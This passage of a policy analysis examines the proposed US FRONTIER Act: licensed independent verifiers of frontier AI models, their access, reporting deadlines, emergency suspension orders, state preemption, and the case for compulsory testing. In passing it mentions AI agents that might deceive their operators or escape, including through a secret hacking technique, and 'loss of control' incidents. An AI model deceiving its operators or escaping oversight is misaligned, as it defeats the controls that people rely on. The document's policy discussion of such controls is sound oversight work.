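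That standard gives a private company a lot of discretion. Suppose an IVO thought a model had a 1 percent chance of contributing to a disaster costing $200 billion, for an expected loss of $2 billion. If the model seemed likely to bring $10 billion in benefits, it would pass, even though the developer's customers and shareholders would get most of the benefits and other people would bear the risk. Competent assessors could also disagree widely about both the expected loss and the benefits.

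The developer would choose and pay both the auditor and the IVO. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the bill would bar the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar fees that depend on the result. An IVO would need a licence from a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

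These rules are much stricter than the White House accord of September, which puts no such conditions on a company's choice of auditor. A developer could still pick the most lenient licensed IVO, and an IVO that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, but the bill does not make clear whether officials could choose the assessor.

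The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few assessors would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But this protection makes losing a licence the main penalty for careless work, so the scheme depends on officials being willing to revoke licences.

### What the assessor could see

An IVO would have a right to the unredacted records, staff and systems that it reasonably needs. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored rules to protect trade secrets and confidential information, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. A developer that refused access could have to pay $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. Apollo Research, by contrast, needs OpenAI's involvement before it can talk substantively to employees who are not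 on an approved list.

The right to see a company's systems probably includes the right to run its models, even those it uses only internally. But the bill defines an assessment as a review of the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and does not require the IVO to run any tests. The under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for assessments, and those requirements would largely determine whether the FRONTIER Act required testing or only document reviews.

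Assessments would not have to come before a launch either. An IVO must report at least every six months, so a company could receive a good report in January, finish a new model in March and release it in April, three months before the next report was due. The IVO would have to file a supplement within seven days if it concluded that new abilities had made its earlier approval invalid, but it could reach that conclusion before the release only if it had already examined the new model.

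The July bill would let officials obtain the full assessment report and its supporting materials, but it gives them no access to the model itself. It doesn't mention CAISI, although the June draft would have had verifiers report to the centre. CAISI's testing would presumably stay voluntary. A separate bill from Obernolte would give the centre a legal basis and authorize its funding. The House Science Committee approved that bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

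### After a failed assessment

The IVO would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not hide or soften a bad one first. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about each recommendation. The IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would have to send the under secretary a summary of the main findings, including that opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report.

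The FRONTIER Act does not directly require a developer to carry out its plan or delay a release. A developer that answered truthfully and on time could keep selling a model that its IVO considered inadequately protected. The under secretary's regulations might require some corrections, and publishing a redacted report would put pressure on the developer.

If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Such a risk means a present or impending danger on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic.

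The secretary could also act without any test result. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could bring a penalty of $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who did so willfully could also face up to ten years in prison.

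This procedure would partly replace the ad hoc approach of June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by private letter. Each order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would get a copy within three days. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could still restrict a model by citing another reason. For example, it could say it was keeping the model out of foreign hands and use export controls, as before.

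The safeguards for developers are also weaker than they look. A company could ask for a hearing on a provisional order, but the secretary who issued the order would also decide the appeal. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review the order until the secretary had issued a final one. Restrictions as short as the 18-day ones on Fable could therefore end before a judge considered the evidence.

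Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that companies could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. This power would help officials stop a model that had already gone wrong, but not detect the risk beforehand.

### Would stricter state laws survive?

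For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The federal duties on frameworks and verification would also have ended after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

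The July bill would override laws on fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and enforce the federal rules, but a state that wanted compulsory outside testing would have to persuade Congress.

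The bill would be stricter than California's SB 53 in several ways. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident do not require any harm. One of the three is loss of control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Courts could also order a company to comply, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

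However, the bill sets no delay for its ban on state rules, while it gives large developers a year to publish a federal framework and hire their first auditor. The under secretary would have up to 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. In the meantime, developers might not have some of these duties under either state or federal law. The word "new" in the ban might spare state laws already in force, but the sponsors' own list of targets suggests otherwise.

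The bill exempts general laws that do not target AI developers. California's case against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so it could probably continue.

Supporters of regulation disagreed about the revision. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption and complained that whistleblowers would have no route to report violations. The June draft had protected employees and contractors who reported violations.

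### The case for compulsory testing

Supporters of mandatory testing argue that voluntary testing depends too much on companies' consent. In September, more than a dozen organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent evaluations and standards set by the government. They argued in the letter, published by ARI (2026), that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Britain's experience supports their argument, since its institute had no legal recourse when it faced losing access to new American models.

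A legal duty would also cover every developer above the threshold, including any with something to hide. Companies that already cooperate would no longer risk falling behind less careful rivals that skip testing to save time. And officials could compare models on the same tests, which they can't do reliably if each company decides when to take part and what to share.

The evidence that government testing adds to companies' own safety work is good but limited. CAISI found a serious attack on ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and British testers led Anthropic to redesign part of a safeguard. Both cases depended on companies that wanted help and shared a lot with the testers. A company under compulsion might supply only what the law required, so compulsory tests could cover more models but reveal less about each one.

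### Objections and replies

A fair objection to required government testing is that CAISI could not examine every frontier model thoroughly with its present staff and money. The FRONTIER Act would give much of the work to private assessors and have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report each year on whether there were enough assessors and whether they were independent.

The bill does less to equip the office in charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the position of under secretary, who must write a long list of regulations. The July text authorizes no money for this, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

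Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after that office licensed the first one with room for a client, so any delay in licensing would also delay the assessments. If the bill passed on 1 June 2027 and the office met its 180-day deadline and licensed an IVO the same day, developers would have until late November 2028 to hire one. The first assessment might not arrive until spring 2029. An administration that disliked the law could postpone the duty indefinitely by licensing no IVOs.

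Trump and many in the industry worry more about losing time to China. But testing needn't stop a launch unless officials find something serious, and much of it can run while the company prepares the product. Anthropic also chose a six-week delay in November, though no law required it. Their concern is stronger for a rule that makes every company wait for a decision, because a queue at an understaffed agency could last much longer than the test.

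Compulsory testing would also give more people access to valuable secrets. Even if testers never hold the weights, an attacker might learn from an assessor's notes where a model's safeguards are weak. The FRONTIER Act would let large developers require auditors to review material on the premises and forbid them to copy it. It would also let an IVO bring in specialist subcontractors under the same confidentiality rules, which would improve the testing but mean that more people could leak something.

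Tests written into law can become outdated quickly. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) argues that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The July bill would let each IVO propose its own methods and a plan for keeping them current. An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. But results from different assessors might not be comparable, and a developer could choose the assessor with the easiest method. A law could reduce both problems by requiring a small set of common tests and a minimum amount of time for experts to attack the model however they like.

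Large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and may welcome rules that burden their competitors. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. The FRONTIER Act, however, would require annual audits only of companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI, which would exempt almost every start-up. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so officials could not extend the duties to a small company that had built a dangerous model cheaply.

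The constitutional objection applies more to reports than to tests, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about advertising, the Supreme Court accepted a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that having to publish its opinion on whether its model might cause a catastrophe is closer to the California requirement.

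A law could meet much of this objection by requiring companies to report facts, such as which tests they ran and what the scores were, and to share more contestable judgements with officials in confidence. A company does not have to say anything to let a tester run its model, so mandatory testing raises less of a free-speech problem. It may raise other constitutional problems, because the Constitution also restricts searches of private premises and protects trade secrets as property. Those limits affect how officials may demand access and what they may publish, but they would be unlikely to rule out a carefully written testing law.

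### Designs between voluntary and compulsory testing

A law could require testing but let the developer choose how to comply. For example, it might require an outside body to test each frontier model for hacking and biological risks, and let a company meet this requirement by joining CAISI's programme or hiring a licensed assessor. Europe's code of practice already works somewhat like this, since a developer can sign it or show compliance with the AI Act in another way.

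Letting companies choose between a government test and a private one would preserve CAISI's cooperative relationships while still requiring an outside test. It could also overload CAISI, because a free government test would be cheaper than a private one. Charging for the government test would help. Common minimum requirements would also help, because without them companies would tend to choose whichever test was easier to pass.

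Cantwell's framework suggests dividing the testing by subject. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national-security expertise, while outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape. This would reserve scarce government staff for the tests that depend on classified knowledge. It would work less well for a danger that falls into both categories, such as an agent that escapes by using a secret hacking technique.

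A law could also require resident examiners. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to verify the safeguards. This resembles METR's arrangement at Anthropic, except that a company could not end it over unwelcome findings.

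The FRONTIER Act could move towards government control with one small change, which is to have the under secretary assign an IVO to each very large developer while the developer still paid. Assessors would then have much less reason to please their clients, and the government would not need to employ hundreds of testers.

Some designs require very little. DLA Piper notes that Virginia's law on independent verification organizations places no requirements on developers. Congress could instead leave testing voluntary but let officials demand access after a serious incident or when a developer refused to cooperate. That would place almost no burden on careful companies and make refusal pointless for the rest. But a power triggered by an incident would come too late for the first incident, so officials would also need to be able to use it on reasonable suspicion, before anyone was hurt.
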